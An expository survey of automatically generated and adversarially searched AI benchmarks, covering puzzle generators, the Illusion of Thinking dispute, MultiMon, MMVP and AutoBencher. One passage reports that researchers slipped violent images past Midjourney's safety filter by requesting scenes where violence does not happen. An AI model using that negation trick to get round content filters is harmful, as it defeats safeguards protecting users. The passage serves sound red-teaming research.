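- With n = 2: Ana has 5 apples, Ben has 8 and Cleo has 6. Ben gives Cleo 3. Cleo gives Ana 4. How many apples does Cleo have now? (Answer: 5)
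- With n = 6: Ana has 7 apples, Ben has 5 and Cleo has 9. Cleo gives Ben 2. Ana gives Cleo 6. Ben gives Ana 4. Cleo gives Ana 5. Ana gives Ben 1. Ben gives Cleo 3. How many apples does Ben have now? (Answer: 1)

The longer problem takes more work to solve but no new idea. Raising n to 200 takes no extra effort, and the program still produces the correct answer along with the problem. That guarantee depends on the details of the program's rules. Without the rule that the giver must have an apple, the program would eventually write a problem in which someone gives away apples they don't have.

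Other puzzles have many correct answers, such as all the routes that cross a map within a budget. For these, the verifier follows the proposed steps and checks each one against the rules. This is convenient because it doesn't require a known solution, but if a puzzle has no solution, the verifier will mark every reply wrong and the puzzle will look very hard.

### What happens when the tasks get longer

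Malek and colleagues built generators for four kinds of task: counting words or letters, logic, word problems and travel planning. In the logic tasks, the solver gets a formula and must pick which of four options makes it true or which is its negation. The word problems resemble the apple puzzle, with additions such as two people swapping their apples or up to 60 irrelevant sentences. In the travel tasks, the solver gets a list of cities and connections and must plan a trip that visits enough cities within a budget.

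They generally gave each model 20 random problems at each setting. The table compares a small and a large setting for four models.

| Task | Setting raised | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words | 1 word in a short paragraph to 6 in a longer one | 100% to 30% | 95% to 35% | 100% to 95% | 95% to 100% |
| Evaluating logic | 4 levels to 12 | 75% to 17% | 100% to 35% | 100% to 35% | 100% to 45% |
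| Word problems | 3 levels of deduction to 9 | 85% to 5% | 100% to 55% | 100% to 35% | 70% to 75% |
| Planning travel | 10 cities, 5 to visit, to 20 cities, 8 to visit | 5% to 0% | 90% to 5% | 95% to 50% | 55% to 75% |

Most scores fell steeply, and on the logic task three of the four models ended up close to the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3, the newest of the four, got clearly worse only on logic. With 20 problems per setting, a score can be off by more than 20 percentage points, so o3's apparent gains on word problems and travel may be noise. A model that does well in the table can still fail at larger settings. o1 scored below 40% when it had to count at least three words in paragraphs of 2,000 words or more.

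DeepSeek R1 picked the right negation only 15% of the time for the smallest formulas, which is worse than guessing, but about 82% of the time for some of the largest. This looks like a fault in the test, because a model that can negate long formulas should be able to negate short ones. The cause may be how the model formatted its answers or how the program parsed them.

Malek and colleagues attribute the failures to guessing as well as compounding errors. On travel tasks, for example, models often tried a few routes and then declared the trip impossible. Malek and colleagues argue that larger settings make the tasks more tedious but not harder. But each extra level can double the length of a logic formula, so one with 12 levels can be 256 times as long as one with four. The paper reports no human scores at any setting, so its description of the tasks as easy "albeit tedious" is a judgment,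 which becomes less convincing as the formulas grow.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

The same study includes 97 well-known puzzles that people edited by hand to make trivial, like the one about chameleons. Another puzzle originally has 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third reverses every third one, and so on, which leaves ten open. In the edited version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 stay open. A Gemini model answered ten for both versions.

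All the models did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.8% to 62.9% and o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. These scores exaggerate how often such edits make models fail, because the writers did adversarial filtering by hand. They were instructed to check that large models still got the altered puzzle wrong, and to try again if they didn't.

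To test whether models were relying on memorized solutions, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the trivial puzzles to new settings, such as replacing chameleons with football fans. Every model did better on the new versions, with o1 rising from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. But a language model wrote these versions, and the researchers kept only those that model could solve. Because the original puzzles were selected for failure and the new ones for success, scores would have risen somewhat even if memorization played no part.

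The wrong answers are better evidence of memorization. On 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 answered incorrectly and nearly copied the solution to the original puzzle. Most of these puzzles are probably obvious to people, but Malek and colleagues report no human scores here either.

### Apple's puzzles and the crossing that nobody could make

A month earlier, researchers at Apple had started a much louder argument with the same kind of test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles with a size setting:

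- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
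- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

For each puzzle size, Shojaee and colleagues took 25 answers per model and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and eight disks take 255 moves. On River Crossing, they mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs need only 11 moves. Near the point of failure, the models started to write less reasoning, even though they were far from their output limit. The researchers suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

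Shojaee and colleagues report no human scores for their puzzles, although a column in the Guardian described AI breaking down over "puzzles a child can do". A child can learn the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, but eight disks require writing out at least 255 moves without a mistake, which is much harder.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, soon pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people, but the study counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure. The simulator checked whether a list of moves broke the rules, but not whether the puzzle could be solved. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to Malek and colleagues, the paper began as a joke, though they consider some of its objections legitimate.

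Lawsen also objected that long answers would not fit. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and each move takes about ten. Twelve disks need 40,950 tokens, which fits, but 13 need 81,910. The token limit can't explain most of the failures, because, as Lawsen concedes, most models failed before nine disks. He suggests that they cut their answers short by choice, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a program instead of a list of moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. Writing the program shows that a model can give the method, but not that it can carry out thousands of steps itself.

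A smaller problem was that the original Blocks World instructions asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding just any solution. The instructions in the revised paper ask only for a sequence of moves.

### Which of Apple's conclusions survive

The revised paper drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. It describes the River Crossing cut as a change in the puzzle's "dynamics" and does not plainly state that the removed River Crossing puzzles were impossible.

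The claim that models make mistakes in long sequences of steps still holds. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so, long before a model could reach its output limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the limit caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth without end.

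Later results contradict the conclusion about River Crossing. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. The hardest case was five pairs in a three-person boat.

The number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard a river-crossing puzzle is. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, so nobody ever leaves their own agent. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings but hardly any thought. With a boat for three, five pairs have no such routine, and six pairs can't cross at all. Increasing a puzzle's size therefore doesn't necessarily make it steadily harder, and anyone who uses a size setting has to check how it affects difficulty.

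Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also gave models the methods for solving two of the puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Performance did not improve, which they took as a sign that models struggle even to follow instructions. Only the Tower of Hanoi result supports this interpretation. Its method leads directly to the solution, whereas the method for Checker Jumping was to try every possible move and back up when stuck, which can take as much work as solving the puzzle without help.

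The broadest conclusion, that reasoning itself collapses, has a simpler rival. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. They propose that small errors in how a model picks out the relevant parts of its text accumulate, and that the answer goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. If c is the length of the task, their formula amounts to:

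accuracy = probability that X < q / (r × c²)

Here r is a small noise rate, q is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one, and X is a chi-squared random variable with q degrees of freedom. If q is 2 and r is 0.0001, for example, the formula gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200, even though the model's method doesn't change. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks and three models. It fit most of the results well, but it was systematically off on some tasks and failed completely in one case.

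Newer models still fail when the puzzles get large enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine adjustable puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer releases have since overtaken. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size.

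Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles get larger, so a sudden drop points to pattern matching. But their own simple formula for compounding errors contradicts this. A solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve the Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12. People make mistakes too, so a puzzle would reveal a weakness peculiar to AI only at a size where models fail and most people still succeed. None of the studies of these puzzles measured how well people do.

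### When a generator becomes training material

Developers can also use a generator with a verifier to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. This requires many problems that a program can grade, which the generator and verifier provide.

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 puzzle generators, covering areas such as algebra, graphs, logic and games. Their settings control a problem's size, its structure, and superficial features such as variable names. The harder settings were difficult for the strong models of the time. On the programming tasks, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini dropped by 72% between the easy and hard settings.

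The size setting that researchers use to keep a test difficult can also help train models to pass it. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model to spell words backward, starting with three letters and adding more whenever it got over 70% right. It learned faster than a model that saw words of all lengths from the start, and ended up better even on the longest words.

To see whether training carried over to unfamiliar tasks, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on some generators and tested it on others. Within a family, the gains were modest. Accuracy on new tasks rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic, but only from zero to 3.3% in games. Training on one family sometimes helped much more with another:

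| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Games | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.3% |

The two experiments used different test problems, so their results don't show that training on another family works better than training on the same one. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to present an answer, because the training rewarded correct formatting and a verifier can only give credit for an answer it can parse.

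Results on outside tests were mixed. After training on the mathematical generators, Qwen's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a small Llama model gained only 1.1 points. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both models gained half a point, which is within the margin of error.

These experiments suggest that publishing a generator can lead to the removal of the failures it exposes, because anyone can download it, produce as many examples as they like of what models get wrong, and train on them until the failures disappear. Such training doesn't always work, as the results on the games show, and a result from a three-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about models at the largest companies. But the supply of training material is growing. *RLVE* (2025) describes a collection of 400 generators with verifiers, also made for training, and developers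 have trained models on synthetic puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. A model that does well on a public generator may have become better at reasoning in general or only at that kind of puzzle. The losses on ARC-style puzzles show that improvement on one family of puzzles doesn't guarantee improvement on another.

### Patterns with more than one answer

The solver of a "continue the pattern" puzzle has to guess the rule, so the text doesn't determine the answer as it does in the apple problem. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, but d if the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice. A generator that used one of these rules would mark the other answer wrong, even though both are reasonable.

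Showing more of the sequence rules out some answers, as a third c would rule out d, but some rule will always fit the terms shown and then continue differently. People usually choose the simplest rule. In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo proposed a way for a program to do the same, by measuring how much information it takes to state each rule.

The measure uses a language model's predictions to score each rule in bits. A word fragment that the model gives a one-in-two chance adds one bit, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance adds about ten. A rule's score is the total for its description, so a short description in familiar words scores low. A puzzle counts as "unquestionable" if all the rules that fit the visible terms and score within a certain margin of the lowest give the same continuation. The margin is the fewest bits needed to add an exception. Without that limit, "the odd numbers,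 except that 8 comes next" could count as an alternative to the odd numbers.

Hernández-Orallo automated the whole process. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote rules such as taking the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, which gives H, H, L, B, B, C. The program ran each rule several times to check that it always produced the same sequence. Gemini then looked for simpler ways to state the rule and for other rules that fit the same terms, such as repeating those six letters forever. If another rule was simple enough to be a plausible alternative, the program showed more terms and checked again. Finally, to confirm that the puzzle was solvable, a small model had to continue the sequence correctly when given a hint.

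With Qwen3-14B used to measure costs, 107 of 151 sequences came out the same on repeated runs, 71 of those were unquestionable, and 51 also passed the final step. With two other small models, 76 and 80 sequences were unquestionable, so whether a puzzle has only one defensible answer depends partly on which model is used.

The check is also weaker than the definition. The definition covers every possible rule, but the program can only compare the rival rules that Gemini generates in one attempt. If Gemini misses a simple alternative, the puzzle passes. The method can catch many ambiguous puzzles, but it can't prove that the remaining ones have a single answer.

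Hernández-Orallo wanted to measure models that may surpass people, so the puzzles don't have to be easy for anyone. He tested them on 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, but not on people. The costs come from a model trained on human writing, which is some reason to expect people to find the same rules simple, but a human panel would have to confirm this. He also suggests running the check on existing tests, and says it might expose weaknesses in ARC-AGI.

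## MultiMon and MMVP: searching image models for systematic errors

Unlike a puzzle generator, capability red-teaming starts from a model and looks for kinds of task that the model gets wrong. MultiMon was an early program that automated this, searching for errors in text-to-image models (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023, *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*). Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its figures are out of date, but later searches still use the idea behind it.

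### Sentences that an encoder treats as the same

An encoder is a model that converts a text or image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Inputs with similar content should get similar embeddings. Many image generators of 2023 used the same encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, to convert the user's text into an embedding, and then generated the image from that. If two sentences call for different images but get almost identical embeddings, the generator will probably produce almost the same image for both, in which case at least one will be wrong.

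Tong and colleagues call this "erroneous agreement". A program can use it to find likely errors without an answer key and without generating images, which is the slow and expensive step.

The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The denominator treats each list as a vector and multiplies the two vectors' lengths. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

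One pair in the paper is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two invented numbers per sentence. Suppose CLIP gives the sentences (4, 3) and (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. If a second encoder gives the sentences (4, 3) and (0, 5), their similarity is 15 / 25 = 0.60. The pair is worth keeping because CLIP barely separates two sentences that the second encoder does separate.

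MultiMon's second encoder was DistilRoBERTa, a small text-only language model. The program compared every pair of sentences in a collection, dropped pairs with a DistilRoBERTa similarity of 0.7 or above, and kept the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. One collection of picture captions contained more than two million suitable pairs.

### Fourteen named patterns

The program then gave the 150 pairs to GPT-4 and asked what general failures they shared. Across two collections of sentences and repeated requests, GPT-4 named 14 failures. It then wrote 82 new pairs for each one. A new pair counted as a success if CLIP rated the similarity of its two sentences above 0.88.

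| Pattern | A new pair | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Few or many | A bowl with many apples / few apples | 98.7% |
| Timing | A child opening a present / about to open one | 96.2% |
| Who does what | A lion hunting a gazelle / the reverse | 91.5% |
| Position | A cat on top of a car / underneath it | 89.6% |
| Exact number | Two children playing soccer / four children | 72.0% |
| Intensity | A light rain / a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
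| Action or state | A dog barking at the mailman / sleeping on the porch | 41.5% |

Negation had the highest success rate, at 100%, and the average over all 14 patterns was 71%. Homonyms (words with several meanings) had the lowest. They were a plausible weakness for GPT-4 to suggest, but only one of the 82 new examples it wrote for them triggered a failure.

When Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess CLIP's weaknesses without showing it the real pairs, it named only two of the 14, and new pairs for those two succeeded 29.3% of the time on average.

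The success rate also depends on which model writes the new pairs. For the same description of the few-or-many pattern, 98.7% of GPT-4's pairs succeeded, compared with 65.8% of pairs by Anthropic's Claude and none by the older GPT-3.5. For homonyms, about half of Claude's pairs succeeded. A low rate can therefore mean either that the weakness isn't real or that the model writing the pairs is bad at producing examples of it.

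High similarity in CLIP doesn't prove that a picture will be wrong, so two of the researchers also judged pictures. They used 100 sentence pairs from MultiMon and 100 control pairs, which GPT-4 had written after seeing random caption pairs. For each pair, one of four text-to-image models generated a picture of each sentence. Without knowing which pairs were controls, the researchers matched each picture to one of the two sentences or to neither. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% of the control pairs.

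Some of that gap probably comes from the wording. The control sentences tended to describe more distinct scenes, which makes it easier to match a picture to the right sentence. The researchers also judged that in about 9% of MultiMon's pairs, both sentences described the same picture, so those pairs were defective. Other pairs are hard to tell apart in a still image, such as a runner crossing the finish line and one who has just crossed it.

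A model's weakness can also become a safety problem. Tong and colleagues used CLIP's trouble with negation to get past the safety filter of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They asked for scenes in which something violent does not happen, and Midjourney drew the violence.

### From confusing photos to simple questions

MultiMon's tasks require a model to draw, and nobody tested how well people could do that. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which Tong wrote with a different team, applies the same idea to photos and turns the results into a test called MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), with questions that people can also try.

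Many models that answer questions about pictures also relied on CLIP, to turn images into numbers. If two photos get nearly the same numbers, the rest of the model has little information about how they differ. The researchers searched two large photo collections for pairs that CLIP rated above 0.95 in similarity and a second encoder, DINOv2, rated below 0.6. DINOv2 learns from images without captions and tends to preserve more visual detail.

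People did the rest by hand. They looked at the pairs, found a detail that CLIP had missed and wrote a question about it with two possible answers, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The finished test has 150 pairs and 300 questions, one for each photo. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25%.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average. GPT-4V, OpenAI's best image model in late 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right, and most of the other models scored below 25%. The human score counts single questions rather than pairs, but even if every human error fell in a different pair, people would have got 91.4% of the pairs right. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when the order of the two answers was swapped, so a preference for the first or second option doesn't explain its errors.

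This search method also avoids the bias toward defective questions that HellaSwag's filter had. MMVP's search chose photos by their embeddings before anyone wrote questions about them, so bad questions were no more likely to be included than good ones.

### Whether the encoder was to blame

GPT-4 sorted the MMVP questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, color and viewpoint. The researchers then compared CLIP's performance on each pattern with that of the question-answering models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, two open models that use CLIP, which suggests that they inherited its weaknesses. But it was 0.79 for Google's Bard, whose encoder was not public, and only 0.31 for GPT-4V. Nine patterns are too few for precise correlations, and some patterns may be hard for any image model.

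Changing the encoder is a better test. Combining CLIP's output with DINOv2's in the original LLaVA raised its MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7%. But MMVP favors DINOv2, because the search had selected photos that DINOv2 could tell apart. Adding MAE, an encoder that played no part in the selection, raised LLaVA-1.5's score only from 24.7% to 27.3%, or four more pairs.

The researchers also tested larger versions of CLIP and similar encoders on the nine patterns, and concluded that size and more training data helped with only two. That version of the test has just 15 pairs per pattern. As *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out, a single pair changes a score by 6.67 points, so scores for individual patterns mean little. OpenAI's CLIP got eight of the 15 color pairs right at one image resolution and three at a higher one.

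### Current models on MMVP

In mid-2026, Wizwand's *vision understanding* page, which collects benchmark scores, ranked GPT-5 first on MMVP with 86.33%. That is exactly 259 of 300 questions and isn't a whole number of pairs, so it is probably a score per question. If so, GPT-5 was about nine points behind the four volunteers and got between 73% and 86% of the pairs right, roughly twice GPT-4V's score. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may have closed the gap.

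Researchers still use MMVP to measure fine-grained perception, as in *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). But progress on its 300 questions doesn't mean models have mastered the skills they test. *HumanSightBench* (2026), released in November, tests several of the same skills with new questions. The highest score among the models it covers, which include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 27.5% on counting and 69.2% on color. Its questions may be harder than MMVP's, so comparing scores on the two tests can't show how much any one skill has improved. Most of the top models' errors on Humanity's First Exam also involved visual perception.

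### Searching with only a model's answers

MultiMon and the search behind MMVP need an encoder's embeddings, which companies rarely share for their commercial models. They also find only errors that begin in the encoder. A program that uses only a model's answers can search any model for any kind of error, but it needs the correct answer to each question.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, describe a system of this kind for text questions:

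1. It starts with questions from an existing test, such as HellaSwag.
2. It picks one of the questions tried so far, and a language model writes a new one. This is either a close variation or a question on a topic that the search has not covered. The writer can search the web and run code to work out the answer.
3. The target model answers, and a judge model compares its reply with the expected answer.
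4. The program repeats this, returning more often to questions that have led to failures.
5. A language model describes each error, and the program groups similar ones. A language model then names the weakness behind each group. It sees typical failures as well as borderline ones, each next to a similar question that the target got right, so that the name isn't too broad.

To decide where to search next, the program gives each question a score:

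score = failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

A question's failure rate is the share of the n new questions written from it that the target got wrong. N is the same count for the question one level up in the search, and β sets how strongly the program favors questions it has rarely tried. If β is 0.5 and N is 12, a question that led to six failures in ten tries scores 0.85, while one that led to one failure in two tries scores 1.06. The program picks the second because two tries give little evidence of how often it leads to failures.

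Huang and colleagues ran the system on 12 models. When GPT-5.2 wrote the new questions, the target models got between 31% and 90% of them wrong, depending on the model and the starting test. Each question cost less than ten cents. The system found 11 groups of errors for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with two among the model's errors on the original tests. But about half of Claude's errors didn't fit any group. This share was between 32% and 46% for the other four models with published figures.

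GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the replies, so its mistakes could look like failures by the target model. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and judgments. However, the search doesn't try to keep questions easy for people. For example, one weakness it found in newer GPT models was hyperfine splitting, a topic in atomic physics.

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, built an answers-only search for failures in image models. They trained one model to write questions about photos and rewarded it when a target model answered a valid question incorrectly. A third model judged the questions and answers. Training the question writer raised the target's failure rate from 32.2% to 47.6%. The questions covered 126 named skills.

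The reward also depended on variety. Without the variety component, the failure rate was even higher, at 66.7%, but the writer kept reusing a few question types, such as "How many".

Jain and colleagues paid crowd workers to check the automatic grading. The workers agreed with 80% of the grader's decisions about whether a question was valid and 75% of its decisions about whether an answer was right, so many of the failures it recorded could be grading errors. The questions also became less simple during training. One asks which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it, which takes people some effort to answer too.

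### Whether named weaknesses hold up

A named weakness is more useful than a list of errors only if models also fail on new examples of it, and it is more useful still if other models share it. MultiMon's new pairs confirmed most of its patterns, but not the one for homonyms. ProbeLLM's error rates are weaker evidence that its named weaknesses predict new errors, because they count questions written during the search, before the program had named any weaknesses.

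Tong and colleagues also tested whether the failures carried over to image generators with other encoders. They tried 27 prompts from the first version of their paper on DeepFloyd, which uses an encoder called T5, and on DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released after the prompts were public. About 70% of the prompts produced wrong images on each model. These prompts had illustrated the paper, so they were probably clearer failures than most. The researchers also reran the whole search on T5 and found eight patterns of failure. Several matched CLIP's, including negation and who does what to whom, but confusion over pronouns was new.

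Jain and colleagues compared failure rates for the same named skills across three of Alibaba's Qwen models. The third is from a newer generation than the other two. For the last row, a larger model wrote the questions.

| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Recognizing logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Spotting small differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
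| Recognizing parts of a screen | 56.6% | 60.9% | 23.5% |
| Recognizing parts of a screen (larger writer) | 54.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

The newest model still had trouble with signs and logos, but mostly stopped having trouble with small differences. Its trouble with screens also seemed to be gone, but it reappeared when a better writer wrote the questions. So when new examples stop causing failures, the model may have improved, or the examples may have been too easy.

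Other studies also found weaknesses that models share. *CritICL* (2026) compared the errors of a small Qwen model with those of one almost fifty times its size and found that seven of the ten most common kinds were the same. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that three leading image models of different designs largely share a small set of recurring errors, such as miscounting and misjudging spatial relations.

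*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped text tasks mainly by which of 18 models failed them, and only slightly by what they were about. Saban then left out one model at a time and used the results of the most similar remaining model to predict which groups the left-out model would fail. These predictions scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Assuming instead that the left-out model would fail whatever most others failed scored 0.74.

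Saban's 2,664 tasks came from established tests, including school arithmetic and basic programming. The frontier models used to select hard tasks all failed the same 836. That many shared failures is suspicious because strong models usually do well on these tests, and some may come from wrong answer keys or faulty grading. Only 1,203 of the 2,424 new tasks that GPT-5.4 wrote to target the groups passed validation.

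## Language models that write the tests: AutoBencher, Automated Capability Discovery and GenOlympiad

A language model can write a whole benchmark, from the choice of topics to the answer key. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4 Turbo, and later systems gave the model more freedom. Someone still has to tell the model what kind of tasks to write, and those instructions only sometimes include making them easy for people. Ease for people can be an objective, a filter that removes unsuitable tasks, or an assumption that nobody tests.

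### AutoBencher treats test writing as optimization

AutoBencher starts from a broad subject, such as history. GPT-4 proposes narrower topics, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution, and writes 50 questions on each. Other models answer the questions, and a program scores each topic on four qualities:

- Importance is a yes-or-no condition. In most subjects, a topic counts as important if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. In mathematics, the researchers decide by hand.
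- Difficulty is 1 minus the accuracy of the best model.
- Separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. If it is close to zero, the test can't tell the models apart.
- Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' accuracies and the accuracies that older tests would predict. If the older tests already predict the order of the models, novelty is zero.

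Among the important topics, the program picks the one with the highest total:

score = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

Suppose four models score 70%, 66%, 62% and 58% on a topic. Difficulty is 0.30, the best model's error rate. The mean score is 64% and the scores differ from it by four points on average, so separation is 0.04. If older tests predict the same order with the middle two models swapped, the rank correlation is 0.8 and novelty is 0.2. Separation is multiplied by 10 in the total, which is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9.

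GPT-4 starts with no information about which topics are hard for models, and without feedback it tends to suggest famous ones. The program therefore runs eight rounds of five topics. In each round it gives GPT-4 a model's accuracy on the earlier topics and asks for new ones on which the model should be less accurate.

### Where the answers come from

A language model that writes test questions from its own knowledge may get the answers wrong, and it can't easily write questions that are too hard for itself. Li and colleagues get around both problems by giving the model information that the tested models don't have, which they call privileged information. For history, economics and science, GPT-4 draws the questions and answers from Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it writes each question together with Python code, which is run to get the answer. For questions in other languages, it writes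 in English and a translation system translates the question.

When GPT-4 wrote economics questions without Wikipedia, the best models answered all of them correctly and the median model scored 95%. When GPT-4 used Wikipedia to write the questions, the best model got about a third of them wrong.

Li and colleagues also had people check the answer keys. Crowd workers judged whether a passage from the source article supported each answer, and doctoral students in computer science checked the mathematics. These reviewers found errors in about 5% of the answers overall, about 3% in mathematics and economics and 7% in history and science.

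This check can miss defective questions, because a question can have several good answers even if the source supports the official one. One published question asks what major advantage Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production, brought to industrial production. The official answer is that factories needed fewer workers. Cheaper goods would also be a sensible answer, but someone who only compares the official answer with the article has no reason to object.

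### AutoBencher's gains

A run of AutoBencher costs about $15, not counting testing all the models on its questions. Li and colleagues report that its tests were 22% harder than existing human-written tests, and that their rank correlation with older results was 27% lower. On questions about Fordism, for example, Google's Gemini Pro fell from sixth on older economics tests to near the bottom of 17 models, while OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from eighth to near the top.

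The paper states that these gains held in every subject, but in its own figures the multilingual questions are less difficult than the existing test (0.113 compared with 0.606).

Li and colleagues tested whether the questions were hard because of their topics or because of how GPT-4 wrote them. They asked crowd workers, who could use Wikipedia, to write challenging questions on the topics AutoBencher had found. The table shows the difficulty of each set of questions, measured as the best model's error rate.

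| Subject | Existing tests | Workers' questions on the same topics | AutoBencher's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.103 | 0.269 | 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.056 | 0.130 | 0.321 |
| Science | 0.400 | 0.268 | 0.475 |

Averaged over the three subjects, AutoBencher's questions were 0.23 more difficult than the existing tests, but the workers' questions were only 0.04 more difficult. So most of the added difficulty came from GPT-4's questions rather than the topics. GPT-4 may have picked more obscure details or written more questions with several good answers. The topics still produced unusual model rankings when people wrote the questions, which supports the claim that AutoBencher finds uneven knowledge.

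A model can have uneven knowledge without failing at anything people find easy. Few people would know the answer to another of AutoBencher's questions, about what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct shelled sea animals, during the Permian extinction. Some of the mathematics questions are much easier, such as finding the probability of drawing an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and then an even one from 2, 4, 6 and 8. But Li and colleagues didn't ask the models to reason step by step, so errors on such questions are weak evidence about models that do.

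AutoBencher neither selects for questions that people find easy nor assumes that its questions are easy for them. Crowd workers rated how important the questions were, but nobody measured how many of the questions people could answer. In principle, the formula could include human accuracy as another term, but it would be the only term that a program couldn't calculate by running models. With 40 topics of 50 questions each, people would have to answer up to 2,000 questions in every run. A model's estimates of human difficulty could replace those answers only if the estimates were reliable.

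### Automated Capability Discovery lets the author choose any task

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, dropped the fixed subjects. In their system, a "scientist" model invents tasks of any kind and tries them on a "subject" model, which can be the same model. The process repeats thousands of times:

1. The program shows the scientist some earlier tasks and whether the subject solved them.
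2. The scientist writes a new family of tasks as a short Python program. It contains two versions of the task, the instructions and a scoring rule. The rule either checks the reply with code or asks GPT-4o to judge it.
3. The subject tries the tasks. The scientist sees the result and can revise its program several times to fix mistakes or adjust the difficulty.
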